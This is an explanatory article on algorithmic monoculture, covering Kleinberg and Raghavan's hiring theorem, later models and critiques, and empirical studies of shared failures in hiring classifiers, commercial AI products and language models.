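# Jon Kleinberg's Monoculture Result and the Debate over Shared Foundation Models

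## What did Kleinberg and Raghavan prove about firms that share an algorithm?

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The standard example is hiring, where an employer with more applications than its staff can read buys a screening tool from an outside vendor, its competitors buy the same tool, and they all see the same scores for the same applicants. The word "monoculture" comes from farming, where a region that plants a single crop can lose its whole harvest to one disease. In polyculture, by contrast, decision-makers use different, independently made evaluations. Later authors have widened "monoculture" to include algorithms that are only similar or that share components. Much of their interest is in foundation models, a term from a 2021 Stanford report for models trained on broad data that developers can adapt to many tasks, of which large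 language models are the best known.

Jon Kleinberg, a computer scientist at Cornell, and Manish Raghavan, now at MIT, proved that two firms can hire worse people on average after both adopt the same algorithm, even when it is more accurate than the human judgement it replaces. Their 2021 paper, *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, gave the first formal model of algorithmic monoculture.

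Discussions of monoculture often conflate three harms, and the theorem concerns only the first, which is that the firms hire worse people on average than they would have by judging separately. The second is repeated rejection of the same person, because an applicant whom the algorithm scores badly gets the same score at every firm. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, point out that someone who appears to have several tries at an opportunity may then have something closer to one. The third is joint failure in a shock, the direct counterpart of the crop disease, in which conditions change, the algorithm stops working, and every user fails at once.

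Repeated rejection, joint failure and lower average quality can each occur without the others. A shared algorithm might raise the average quality of hires while leading every firm to reject the same applicant, and average quality might fall without any shock. Kleinberg and Raghavan treated repeated rejection and joint failure as concerns that others had already raised. They challenged an assumption behind the warnings about shocks, that a more accurate shared algorithm must at least improve decisions in normal times.

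### The hiring model and a worked example

In the model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Every candidate has a true value, which is the same for both firms and which neither firm can see. Each firm therefore relies on a ranking, which it can get from its own human evaluator or buy from the only vendor of an algorithm. Both sources make mistakes, and an accuracy parameter sets how close a ranking tends to come to the true order. The algorithm is more accurate than the human evaluators. The two evaluators err independently, but if both firms buy from the vendor, they receive exactly the same list, including its mistakes.

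A random draw then decides which firm goes first. That firm hires the top candidate on its list, the other hires the highest-ranked candidate still available on its own list, and candidates accept whatever offer they get. Kleinberg and Raghavan measure success by social welfare, the total value of everyone the firms hire.

A small example shows the mechanism. The figures below are calculated with the Mallows model, a standard formula for noisy rankings and one of those that Kleinberg and Raghavan analyse. It gives a ranking the probability φ^(−d)/Z, where d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ is the accuracy, and Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. At an accuracy of 2, each additional misordered pair halves the probability of a ranking. In this example, three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0, the human evaluators have an accuracy of 2, and the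 algorithm has an accuracy of 2.15. A human then ranks the best candidate first about 57 percent of the time, and the algorithm about 59 percent. The expected value of each firm's hire, averaged over the random hiring order, is as follows.

| Rankings in use | Firm using the algorithm | Firm using a human | Total for both firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both human | – | 6.21 | 12.41 |
| One of each | 6.36 | 6.15 | 12.51 |
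| Both algorithm | 6.17 | – | 12.33 |

Suppose both firms start with human evaluators. Either firm can raise the expected quality of its hire from 6.21 to 6.36 by buying the algorithm, which lowers its rival's to 6.15. The rival can then raise its own to 6.17 by buying the algorithm too. Both firms are now worse off, at 6.17 instead of 6.21, but neither gains if it alone goes back to a human evaluator.

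The shared algorithm helps whichever firm hires first, raising the expected value of its hire from 7.14 to 7.33. It hurts the firm that hires second, which has to take the list's runner-up, who is worth 5.00 on average. If each firm had used its own human evaluator, the second firm's hire would have been worth 5.27 on average. The chance that neither firm hires the best candidate rises from 11.6 to 12.9 percent.

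### The theorem and its proof

Two conditions on the way rankings go wrong are enough to produce this pattern in general. Kleinberg and Raghavan call one of them a preference for the first position. Take two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ, and look only at the cases where they disagree about who is best. The condition holds if the candidate at the top of π is still worth more, on average, than the candidate in second place on π:

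E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0,

where π₁ and π₂ are the values of the candidates in first and second place. This turns out to be equivalent to a preference for independence. A firm that hires second does better with a fresh ranking than with the list its rival has just used, provided the two are equally accurate. Kleinberg and Raghavan illustrate the point with a committee that has two posts to fill. Having hired its top choice, the committee could take the runner-up from the same meeting, or it could reconvene the next day, rank everyone again and hire the best person left. Under this condition it should reconvene.

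The other condition, a preference for weaker competition, is that a firm that hires second, using a human evaluator, does better when the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the first firm is then more likely to leave a good candidate behind. In the worked example, the second firm can expect 5.27 after a rival with a human evaluator and 5.16 after a rival with the algorithm.

When both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is some higher level of algorithmic accuracy at which each firm does strictly better with the algorithm, whatever its rival does, even though social welfare would be higher if both firms used humans.

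The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as a human evaluator and then raises its accuracy. If a firm's rival uses a human, any improvement makes the algorithm the better choice. If the rival uses the algorithm, the firm at first prefers a human, because of the preference for the first position, but it prefers to share the algorithm once the algorithm is nearly perfect. Expected values change continuously with accuracy, so at some level in between, the firm does equally well with either choice against a rival that uses the algorithm. By the preference for weaker competition, it would do better by a definite margin at that level if both firms used humans. Raising the accuracy slightly further makes the algorithm strictly better for each firm, whatever its rival uses, but is too small a change to eliminate that margin, so both firms would still do better if both used humans.

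Kleinberg and Raghavan liken the outcome to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows all drivers because each of them gains by taking it. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which Raghavan wrote with the philosopher Brian Hedden, also relates the outcome to the prisoner's dilemma. In both comparisons, individually sensible choices leave everyone worse off.

### How large the loss is, and when it disappears

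The theorem proves that a harmful range of algorithm accuracies exists, but not that the range is wide or the loss large. In the worked example, the range runs from roughly 2.14 to 2.22. Below it, a firm whose rival has the algorithm prefers to keep its human evaluator, and above it, two firms with the algorithm do better than two firms with human evaluators. At an accuracy of 2.15, the loss in total value is about 0.7 percent.

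The effects in the 2021 paper are similar in size. With three candidates, values drawn from a uniform distribution centred on zero and Gaussian (bell-curve) errors, Kleinberg and Raghavan found accuracies at which welfare is about 4 percent lower than with two human evaluators. In a case they computed with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets about .551 with the shared algorithm and about .552 with human evaluators. They left open whether the paradox arises for every set of candidate values when there are more than two firms.

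The result also depends on the kind of mistakes evaluators make. The Mallows model always satisfies both conditions, but it does not account for how far apart candidates are. A brilliant and a hopeless applicant who are adjacent in the true order are as likely to change places as two near-equals, so Kleinberg and Raghavan advise some caution. They also studied models in which an evaluator perceives each candidate's value plus a random error. For these models, they proved the result for three candidates with either Gaussian errors or Laplacian errors, whose distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails. With 15 candidates and Laplacian errors, the preference for the first position can fail, and a firm may then do better with its competitor's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

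Under another standard model, Plackett-Luce, monoculture has no effect. That model builds a ranking by drawing candidates one at a time, with better candidates more likely to be drawn early. Once the first firm has hired someone, the next name on its list and the top remaining name on a fresh list have the same distribution. A fresh ranking therefore gives the next firm no advantage over the old one, so every firm should use the most accurate ranking available.

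### Many firms, and the view from the applicants' side

Two firms can make at most two independent evaluations of each applicant, which limits how much information they can lose by sharing an algorithm. In *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), Peng and Garg modelled a market with many firms, a fixed number of jobs and more applicants than jobs. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus a random error. Under monoculture, the error for a given applicant is the same at every firm, while under polyculture each firm draws its own. Applicants accept the offer they like best.

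In this market every firm ends up with the same cutoff score, so an applicant under polyculture gets a job if their highest score clears it. If extreme errors are rare enough, as they are with Gaussian errors, each applicant's most favorable error out of a great many is nearly the same size. These errors raise everyone's highest score by about the same amount, so the scores mostly preserve the applicants' true order. As the number of firms grows, the probability that only the best applicants get jobs approaches one, even though the firms share no information. Under monoculture, adding firms does not change the quality of hires. The gap can therefore become far larger than in the model with two firms, and polyculture can produce better hires even when each firm's own evaluation is much noisier than the shared algorithm.

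The result depends heavily on the assumption about errors. Peng and Garg later showed that when extreme errors are common, polyculture with many firms amounts to hiring at random. They also ran simulations with prediction models trained on American income data, in which five firms each had 1,000 places to fill. The market with five different models selected more accurately than every one of the corresponding single-model markets in 47 of 50 trials in Texas, but in only 19 of 50 in California.

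On average, applicants do better under monoculture, because someone who clears the cutoff at one firm clears it at all of them and can take the job they most want. Under polyculture, an applicant may get an offer from their fifth choice but not their first. But some strong applicants become less likely to find any job under monoculture, because a single bad score counts at every firm.

The same model complicates the worry about repeated rejection. If the number of jobs is fixed and firms fill them all, monoculture changes who is left without a job but not how many people are. Hedden and Raghavan use this point to argue that sharing an algorithm need not increase exclusion. The point has less force where places are not scarce, as when a bank lends to everyone it considers creditworthy. Cohen and colleagues study such decisions, in which each model accepts or rejects a person regardless of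 how many others it accepts. Suppose a model has a 20 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a certain person. Five models trained on separate samples of data would all reject that person about 0.03 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for five copies of one model. Firms that train different models on the same data may get little of this protection. If the data include nobody from some small group of qualified people, every model may reject the whole group.

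Polyculture contributes independent information in these models, and Hedden and Raghavan observe that a single algorithm could in principle contain all of it. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates and compared ordinary monoculture, polyculture, and a monoculture whose one algorithm averages the separate estimates of all the firms. The averaging algorithm selected the best people, polyculture did almost as well, and ordinary monoculture did worst. Someone would have to collect the firms' estimates first, and Hedden and Raghavan concede that this may not be worthwhile. They also note that real evaluators, human or automated, tend to share some of their mistakes, which shrinks polyculture's advantage over ordinary monoculture.

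### Firms that adapt, and a limit on the loss

Firms in the 2021 model choose where to get a ranking and then follow it mechanically. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, instead take the shared scores as given and let firms choose which applicants to interview. A score is the probability that an applicant passes an interview, and each firm can interview only a limited share of the pool. If two firms can each interview a fifth of the pool and both choose the top fifth, they compete for the same people. At equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its plan alone, they divide the top two-fifths between them. If scores are evenly spread and anyone who passes one firm's interview would also pass the other's, this division raises the share of the pool that finds work from 18 to 32 percent.

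As interview capacity shrinks, the gain from such strategic behaviour approaches a factor equal to the number of firms, and the equilibrium comes close to what a central planner could achieve. But Baek and colleagues count successful hires, not their quality, so their result does not undo the loss in the 2021 theorem. Their result also requires firms to know how many rivals are pursuing each applicant. Even in a simple case, a firm would need hundreds of observations to work this out from its own records, so Baek and colleagues want hiring platforms to publish the information.

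Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2025) proved a general limit on the loss in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*. This Kleinberg is Robert, Jon's younger brother. The price of anarchy is the highest welfare that any combination of choices could produce, divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium. In a generalised version of the 2021 model, with any number of firms and of rankings to choose from, this ratio is at most 2. Firms that pursue their own interests therefore get at least half of the best welfare available to them in any equilibrium.

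The proof compares the equilibrium with the best combination of choices. Consider the people firms hire in the best combination. At equilibrium, other firms have already hired some of them before the firm that hires them in the best combination takes its turn, and the rest are still available. If those already hired account for at least half of the group's value, the equilibrium already includes half of the best welfare. Otherwise, those still available account for more than half, and firms could obtain that much by switching, one at a time, to the rankings they use in the best combination. No firm gains by switching at an equilibrium, so the firms must already be getting at least as much. The proof requires rankings that are at least as likely to put any two candidates in the right order as in the wrong one, with everything else about the ranking held fixed. Without that requirement, the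 loss can grow in proportion to the number of firms.

A guarantee of one half still allows a serious loss, and Robert Kleinberg and colleagues constructed cases that approach that limit as the number of firms grows. Typical losses may be much smaller. In the worked example, the best combination is one firm using the algorithm and one using a human, and the equilibrium reaches 98.5 percent of that combination's total.

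The guarantee also assumes that no candidate has a negative value. Jon Kleinberg and Raghavan made no such assumption, since a worker can cost a firm more in wages than they produce, and they showed that welfare can then be positive at the optimum and negative at the equilibrium. If each firm in the worked example pays its hire 6.19 in wages, whoever that is, the rankings and the firms' choices don't change, because the Mallows formula depends only on the order of the candidates. Two firms with human evaluators now make a profit of about 0.02 each, and two firms with the algorithm lose about 0.02 each. The difference per firm is still 0.04, but a ratio between a gain and a loss can't express how much worse the equilibrium is.

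## How did a result about hiring become a concern about foundation models?

Researchers at Stanford made the connection in August 2021, the same year Kleinberg and Raghavan published their theorem. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues coined the term "foundation model" and warned of "homogenization". They used the word both for how developers build AI systems and for how those systems treat people.

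In the introduction, homogenization means that developers of very different applications come to rely on the same few methods and models. Machine learning let them reuse one learning algorithm for many tasks, deep learning let them reuse one network architecture, and foundation models let them reuse the trained model itself. By 2021, almost all of the best language-processing systems were adaptations of a handful of models such as BERT and T5. Every system built on one of those models could benefit from improvements to it but could also inherit its flaws. Those flaws are hard to find in advance because many of a foundation model's abilities emerge in training without anyone specifying them.

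In the chapter on ethics, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and eight co-authors use the same word, "homogenization", for the consistent and arbitrary rejection, misclassification or ill-treatment of individuals. They take the word from an earlier article by Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman, and they cite Kleinberg and Raghavan for the idea of algorithmic monoculture.

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2021), Creel and Hellman asked when an arbitrary decision wrongs the person it affects. In their view, an employer who arbitrarily interviews only people with purple shoelaces does not wrong the other applicants, because employers have no general duty to applicants to choose efficiently. The moral problem begins when one algorithm replaces thousands of human decision-makers and its quirks exclude the same person from a large part of the market for jobs or credit. An algorithm can do this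 and still pass the usual tests of fairness, which compare groups. Creel and Hellman also applied the argument to different algorithms based on the same data, which went beyond the single shared algorithm of the 2021 theorem.

Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues at Stanford borrowed the term "monoculture" from Kleinberg and Raghavan, but they were concerned that different tools adapted from one model would fail the same person. The theorem doesn't imply this, because it concerns the average quality of hires. To support their concern, they drew on an analogy with a faulty part used in many cars or aircraft, and on what researchers knew about shared training data. Image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, often relied on the same misleading cues, such as green grass in the background as a sign of a cow.

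They also wrote that homogenization "is not inevitable". Developers can broaden the range of perspectives in their training data, and they may be able to remove a fault when they adapt a model. A single model can also produce varied outputs. In one study, dialogue systems scored differently on measures of social bias depending on which demographic "persona" they adopted. Varied outputs suit systems that generate text, but they would do little for an applicant whom a screening tool has rejected. They said that further research was needed on how far shared data leads to uniform failures.

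### From a shared algorithm to shared components

Creel took up that question a year later with Bommasani and three other Stanford computer scientists. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022) widened the definition of monoculture to include similar systems and systems that share components, such as training data or a foundation model. They also measured harm to the people being judged rather than to the firms making the decisions, as Kleinberg and Raghavan had done.

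They called this harm outcome homogenization, the extent to which the same people get the same outcome, especially a bad one, from every decision-maker they meet. A systemic failure occurs when every decision-maker fails or rejects the same person. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that these failures become more common when systems share components.

To test it, they needed a measure that would not simply rise whenever systems became less accurate. They divided the observed rate of systemic failure by the rate that chance would predict:

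H = P(all k decision-makers fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ),

where f₁ is the share of people whom the first decision-maker fails, and so on. A value of 1 means that failures coincide as often as they would if they were unrelated.

Suppose three employers each reject 40 percent of applicants. If their decisions were independent, all three would reject the same person 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If all three in fact reject the same 12 percent of applicants, the ratio of the actual rate to the expected rate is 0.12/0.064, or about 1.9. If they used the same algorithm with the same cutoff, they would all reject the same 40 percent, and the ratio would be 6.25.

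A ratio above 1 can arise without a shared algorithm. Suppose half of the applicants are weak, and each employer independently rejects 70 percent of the weak ones and 10 percent of the others. Each employer still rejects 40 percent overall, but about 17 percent of applicants are rejected by all three, which gives a ratio of about 2.7. These employers share nothing except some ability to recognise a weak application. A fair test of the hypothesis must therefore compare systems that share a component with otherwise similar systems that do not.

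The ratio also doesn't measure how many people are rejected everywhere. If each employer rejected 60 percent of applicants, and 30 percent were rejected by all three, the ratio would fall to about 1.4, although far more people would have no offer than in the original example. Bommasani and colleagues accepted this limitation because they wanted to detect cases in which generally accurate systems repeatedly fail the same few people.

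### What the experiments found

Outcome homogenization is hard to measure in a real market because companies seldom disclose which components they use, and privacy rules can prevent researchers from linking one person's results across companies. Bommasani and colleagues instead used public datasets and counted a wrong prediction as a failure.

Their experiments on shared data used records of 1,000 German credit contracts and an American census survey of 3.6 million people. For the credit records, one model predicted whether a loan was good or bad and another whether the amount exceeded 2,000. For the census data, three models predicted a person's employment, income relative to the poverty line, and health insurance. The models either all learned from the same sample of people or each learned from its own sample of the same size, drawn from the same population.

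Sharing the sample usually led to more people whom every model got wrong, though in parts of the census results separate samples produced as much homogenization or more. Average error rates were nearly identical in both conditions, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Checking racial groups would also have missed much of it. In the census results, the ratio for groups stayed close to 1 while the ratio for individuals was higher, which explains the paper's title.

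These models were small, and the sharing was mild because even the separate samples came from the same population. The two conditions converged as the samples grew. The models also performed different tasks, so the results show that errors about one person can coincide across tasks, but not how often several employers would reject the same applicant for similar jobs.

The experiments with foundation models gave mixed results. For images, Bommasani and colleagues used CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text, and asked whether celebrities in photographs were wearing earrings or a necklace. They compared three ways of building a classifier:

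- Training from scratch uses only the celebrity photographs and no foundation model.
- Linear probing leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains a simple classifier on its output.
- Fine-tuning adjusts all of the foundation model's parameters for the new task.

If sharing a model causes homogenization, probing should produce the most and training from scratch the least. Probing did produce more than fine-tuning, but training from scratch produced the most.

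Bommasani and colleagues conjectured that shared data explained the surprising result. The models trained from scratch had no foundation model in common, but they had all learned only from the same celebrity photographs and could pick up the peculiarities of that collection. CLIP had already learned from a much larger and more varied set of images, which may have kept the classifiers built on it from relying on those peculiarities. The experiments did not test this conjecture directly, but if it is right, a broad foundation model could sometimes make failures less uniform than a narrow shared dataset does.

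For text, Bommasani and colleagues used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, to classify film reviews, news articles, questions and hate speech. Probing produced the most homogenization, as they had predicted. They also tried BitFit, which leaves 99.92 percent of the model's parameters unchanged and so should have behaved much like probing if the number of shared parameters were what mattered. Instead, it produced about as much homogenization as fine-tuning, which changes every parameter. They concluded that counting parameters was probably the wrong way to think about sharing.

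The language results are weaker evidence about individuals because the four datasets had no people in common and the experiments compared texts grouped by gender. The language experiments also included no model trained from scratch. Neither set of experiments compared systems built on one foundation model with systems built on several, which is the comparison that matters most for a market where developers can choose between suppliers.

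### What the theorem's authors have said

Neither Kleinberg nor Raghavan helped write the Stanford report or *Picking on the Same Person*, and the extension to foundation models should not be attributed to Kleinberg. In an interview with Horwich, *Social policy in the age of algorithms* (2022), Kleinberg discussed monoculture in the screening of résumés and loan applications. He mentioned repeated rejection and joint failure, and gave the example of lenders who all misjudge financial histories after the pandemic because they share a model trained before it. His 2025 talk on generative AI at the machine-learning conference ICML, *AI's Models of the World, and Ours*, was about a different problem, which arises when an AI system's model of the world does not match its users'.

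Raghavan returned to monoculture in 2026 and, with Hedden, defended it as less of a problem than its critics suppose. They describe exclusion as the most prominent objection in the literature and name Creel and her various co-authors as the objection's main proponents. Their analysis mainly concerns hiring. They assume that algorithms make the whole decision, because if this extreme case is fairly harmless, milder ones probably are too.

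### Does monoculture exclude more people?

Bommasani and colleagues accepted that repeated rejection can be justified. If applicants outnumber jobs, some of them must go without, and law firms are right to turn away anyone who has not passed the bar exam. To explain when exclusion is wrong, the researchers drew on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who argues that members of a just society must be able to relate to one another as equals. Being unable to get any work, education or credit threatens that equal standing in a way that losing one job or loan does not.

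Hedden and Raghavan reply that, with a fixed number of jobs, equally many people are left unemployed under monoculture and polyculture. Their reply concerns who finally gets hired, whereas Creel has focused on the earlier stage of résumé screening, where polyculture gives more applicants a chance of having a human read their résumé. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this chance is worth much to people who still do not get a job. They compare such applicants to a sports team that had a chance of winning the championship when the season began but missed the playoffs.

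The reply also assumes that firms fill the same number of jobs with or without monoculture. Baek and colleagues showed that firms may fill fewer if they all interview the same few applicants. Hedden and Raghavan call such congestion a small caveat, but its size is an empirical question. The total number of jobs filled also doesn't show who is left without one. In Peng and Garg's model of monoculture, a single error can keep a strong candidate from getting any job. Hedden and Raghavan treat this as a loss of accuracy, but for the candidate it is also the arbitrary exclusion that Creel and Hellman described.

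A related worry is that monoculture might exclude an entire social group. Suppose 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates. Under monoculture, a group of ten goes without work only if the shared algorithm ranks all ten at the bottom. Hedden and Raghavan point out that polyculture can exclude the group even if the 90 algorithms don't all rank it at the bottom, because a candidate whom every firm ranks second gets no job if each firm has a different favourite. If the rankings are random, any given group is equally likely to miss out under either system. Monoculture is worse if every available algorithm is extremely biased against one group or another, but polyculture is worse if none is, because it can still exclude a group that no algorithm ranks last.

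They find none of these assumptions obviously more realistic than the others. The component-sharing hypothesis matters when choosing among them, because a group gains little from being judged by 90 algorithms if all 90 have learned the same bias from the same data. Monoculture may even have an advantage here, since investigators can trace discrimination more easily when one ranking determines who gets hired.

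Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether monoculture would leave the same people unemployed year after year. They give an example in which polyculture does this. One firm ranks three candidates A, B, C, and another ranks them C, B, A, so the firms hire A and C. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again, and B remains unemployed. If the firms had shared a single ranking and reversed it, a different candidate would have been left out the second year. The example shows that polyculture can be more rigid than monoculture, but not that it usually is.

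A shared algorithm that penalises a lasting trait could reject the same person for years. Hedden and Raghavan themselves cite the case of Kyle Behm, which the writer Cathy O'Neil publicised. Behm was rejected for one job after another and eventually learned that the firms all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Hedden and Raghavan's argument about numbers is weakest where one person's failure doesn't open a place for someone else. If several speech-recognition systems cannot understand someone's accent, no other user benefits. The same is true of many uses of foundation models, and of the prediction tasks in the 2022 experiments. Hedden and Raghavan accept the general point and give the example of film awards. Every jury can choose the same actor, so juries that shared a ranking would leave out more people. They leave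 medicine and criminal justice to later work.

### Effort and gaming

If every employer uses the same score, a rejected applicant may have little reason to improve their application and try again elsewhere. Hedden and Raghavan had heard this worry in conversation but had not found it in the literature. They reply that it applies only to an algorithm that ignores what people can change, and that the extra chances under polyculture tend to go to people who can afford to pursue them.

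Their example is American college admissions. Suppose half of all colleges accept only the SAT and half only the ACT, two competing entrance tests. A student with the time and money to prepare for both can apply to every college, while others can apply to only half. If every college accepts either test, a student who can prepare for only one can also apply everywhere, so preparing for both is no longer an advantage. Some students gain and others lose, so the example gives no general reason to prefer either system.

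The opposite worry is that a single algorithm gives everyone the same target to game. In an earlier model by Kleinberg and Raghavan, gaming does work best against a single evaluation. Hedden and Raghavan answer that an applicant facing many algorithms might game just one of them, and that a shared algorithm could average many different scores. If it averages ten, a trick that adds ten points to one score raises the average by one point, while a real improvement that adds two points to each score raises it by two. This defence works only if the ten scores have different weaknesses, and one trick might raise them all if they come from systems built on the same foundation model.

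### Can one algorithm do the work of many?

The objection that Hedden and Raghavan find perhaps most compelling is that monoculture may stop people from discovering good options. They model this as a repeated choice between two options of unknown quality, in which each person picks whichever has the better record so far. If the better option has an unlucky start, people may abandon it for good and never learn of their mistake.

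Under monoculture, everyone consults one shared record, while under polyculture different groups keep separate ones. Someone who later pooled the separate records would eventually identify the better option as long as at least one group had stuck with it. Suppose that, given the data everyone starts with, the users of any one record have a 20 percent chance of settling on the worse option. With three separate records, the chance that all three groups settle on it is 0.8 percent. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough period, monoculture is always more likely than polyculture to end with everyone settled on the worse option.

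Hiring reduces the problem because firms cannot all employ the same person, so they have to try candidates further down the list. Polyculture still did better in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. In practice, online platforms such as Netflix also deliberately try options that look less promising, and users with unusual tastes unintentionally provide some of the same information.

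Hedden and Raghavan propose solving this problem by combining a polyculture's many algorithms into one ensemble, which is also their remedy for the loss of accuracy in a single round of hiring. The ensemble could at least simulate the polyculture and reproduce its decisions. It can often do better, because each firm in a polyculture uses only its own estimate. In their one-round simulations, each firm's estimate has a typical error of 0.5, on a scale where candidates' true values have a standard deviation of 1. Averaging ten independent estimates reduces that error to about 0.16. In the repeated simulations, a monoculture that began with all the firms' information chose better candidates than polyculture did and was about as good at revealing who the best candidates were.

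The practical obstacle is collecting those estimates. If one firm gives applicants a personality test and another studies their social media, a combined algorithm needs both kinds of data for everyone. To include the judgement of individual hiring managers, its developer would have to ask them all, which might defeat the purpose of automating the decision. Hedden and Raghavan expect competition to help, because a firm with new information can hire good people the shared algorithm overlooked.

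An ensemble of this kind gains from combining separate judgements whose errors partly cancel out. Training a foundation model on a great deal of data does not by itself make it such an ensemble. Even a true ensemble leaves the danger of joint failure, an objection that Hedden and Raghavan do not assess.

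## Do systems with shared origins fail the same people and make the same mistakes?

Competing commercial systems fail the same people more often than they would by chance, but researchers seldom know what those systems share. Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, examined products that classify facial expressions, spoken commands or the sentiment of a text, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. They compared three products on each of eleven datasets. On one set of about 15,000 face photographs, the products misread 28, 34 and 39 percent of the images. If their errors had been unrelated, all three would have misread the same 4 percent of the images, but they misread the same 15 percent. The other ten datasets showed the same pattern.

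When one product became more accurate, on average only 10 percent of the gain came from cases that both rivals got wrong, although such cases made up 27 percent of the errors it could have corrected.

People can also fail on the same cases. On 656 images of skin lesions, two dermatologists' errors overlapped even more than two diagnostic models' errors did. But the models' shared failures were concentrated among patients with the darkest skin, where they exceeded chance by 8.2 percentage points, while the dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone. Toups and colleagues suspected that shared data and components explained part of the pattern of shared failures in commercial products, but could not test this because companies disclose so little about how they build those products.

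### One vendor and 156 employers

Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied a case where the common source is known. They obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers. The records cover about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

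Applicants played 12 or 16 short online games meant to measure traits such as appetite for risk, processing speed and altruism. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game play of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The classifier recommended some applicants and turned down the rest, about 42 percent of applications on average. Employers made the final decisions, but Bommasani and colleagues count a missing recommendation as a rejection because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, too many for staff to read.

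Employers rarely shared an identical classifier. Only 42 models served more than one company, and few people applied to two companies that used the same one. But the classifiers shared a vendor and a training method, and they relied on the same evidence about each applicant. Anyone who applied again within 330 days kept their old game results, so one poor session could count against them at several employers.

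Among people who applied to four positions, 10 percent got no recommendation. If the decisions had been independent, that share would have been about 3 percent, according to a rough calculation from the average rejection rate. Among those who applied to ten positions, 4 percent got no recommendation. The share fell as people applied to more positions, but more slowly than it would have if the decisions had been independent.

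For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. The companies did not all use the same screening vendor, and they jointly rejected applicants about as often as they would have if each had decided independently. For example, 0.5 percent of the fictitious applicants with 20 applications heard back from no company, compared with the 0.4 percent expected under independence.

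The contrast is weaker evidence against a shared vendor than it looks. Kline and his co-authors designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability, and that alone can make rejections coincide. The pymetrics records contain no separate measure of applicants' ability, so it is impossible to tell from them how much of the excess comes from the vendor and how much from differences in ability.

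The people who applied many times may also be unusual. About 84 percent of applicants applied only once, and 522 applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4 percent figure represents about 21 people. Someone who finds a job usually stops looking, so low scorers could be overrepresented among those who keep applying.

A simulation removes much of this second problem. Because a classifier always gives the same score for the same game results, pymetrics could calculate how people would have fared at positions they never applied for. Bommasani and colleagues drew 1,000 applicants at random and obtained results for 939 of them from 495 models. Each of the 939 got recommendations from at least 52 models, or 11 percent of the total.

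Nobody applies everywhere, so the researchers also simulated a more realistic search. Each person could apply to any model that had screened someone who also applied to one of that person's actual choices, which raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew a fixed number of these at random. People needed 25 applications to bring the chance of universal rejection below 0.1 percent, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent. A few people with very low scores can account for much of this gap. If the applicant with 52 recommendations chose 25 of the 495 models at random, all 25 would reject them about 6 percent of the time.

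The same records contain racial disparities that disappear in the overall totals. American regulators may investigate when an employer selects one group at less than four-fifths the rate of the most successful group and the difference is statistically significant. Across all positions, the classifiers recommended 52.5 percent of Black applicants and 58.3 percent of white applicants, which is well within that limit. But opposite biases in different positions can cancel out when the figures are pooled. For example, a vendor that recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses could still have balanced totals.

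When each position was tested separately, 10.6 percent of positions failed the test for Black applicants and 5.3 percent failed for Asian applicants. These positions received 26 percent of all applications from Black applicants and 15 percent of those from Asian applicants. If Black and Asian applicants to these positions had been recommended at the rate of the most successful group, they would have received about 11,500 and 29,300 more recommendations, respectively. The disparities appeared even though the games include no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove racial bias from each model. A failed test does not by itself make a practice illegal. The results also do not show that sharing a vendor caused the disparities without a similar count for employers that use separate vendors.

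The study therefore documents repeated rejection by one vendor's game-based classifiers at the screening stage. It does not track which applicants eventually found work, the outcome that matters to Hedden and Raghavan when they doubt that monoculture increases exclusion. The classifiers also were not foundation models.

### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Evidence on language models comes mostly from tests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used models' answers to more than 10,000 multiple-choice questions from each of two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Counting only those questions keeps two good models from seeming similar merely because both are usually right.

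| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Shared origins explain part of this agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, having the same developer raised the agreement rate by about 7 percentage points, and having the same basic architecture raised it by about 8. On HELM, where architecture information was often unavailable, having the same developer raised it by about 2 points. But on the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures still agreed about 40 percent of the time, three times the rate for random guessing. The recorded links in developer and architecture therefore don't explain most of the agreement, which could come from common training data or from wrong answers that any model would be likely to choose.

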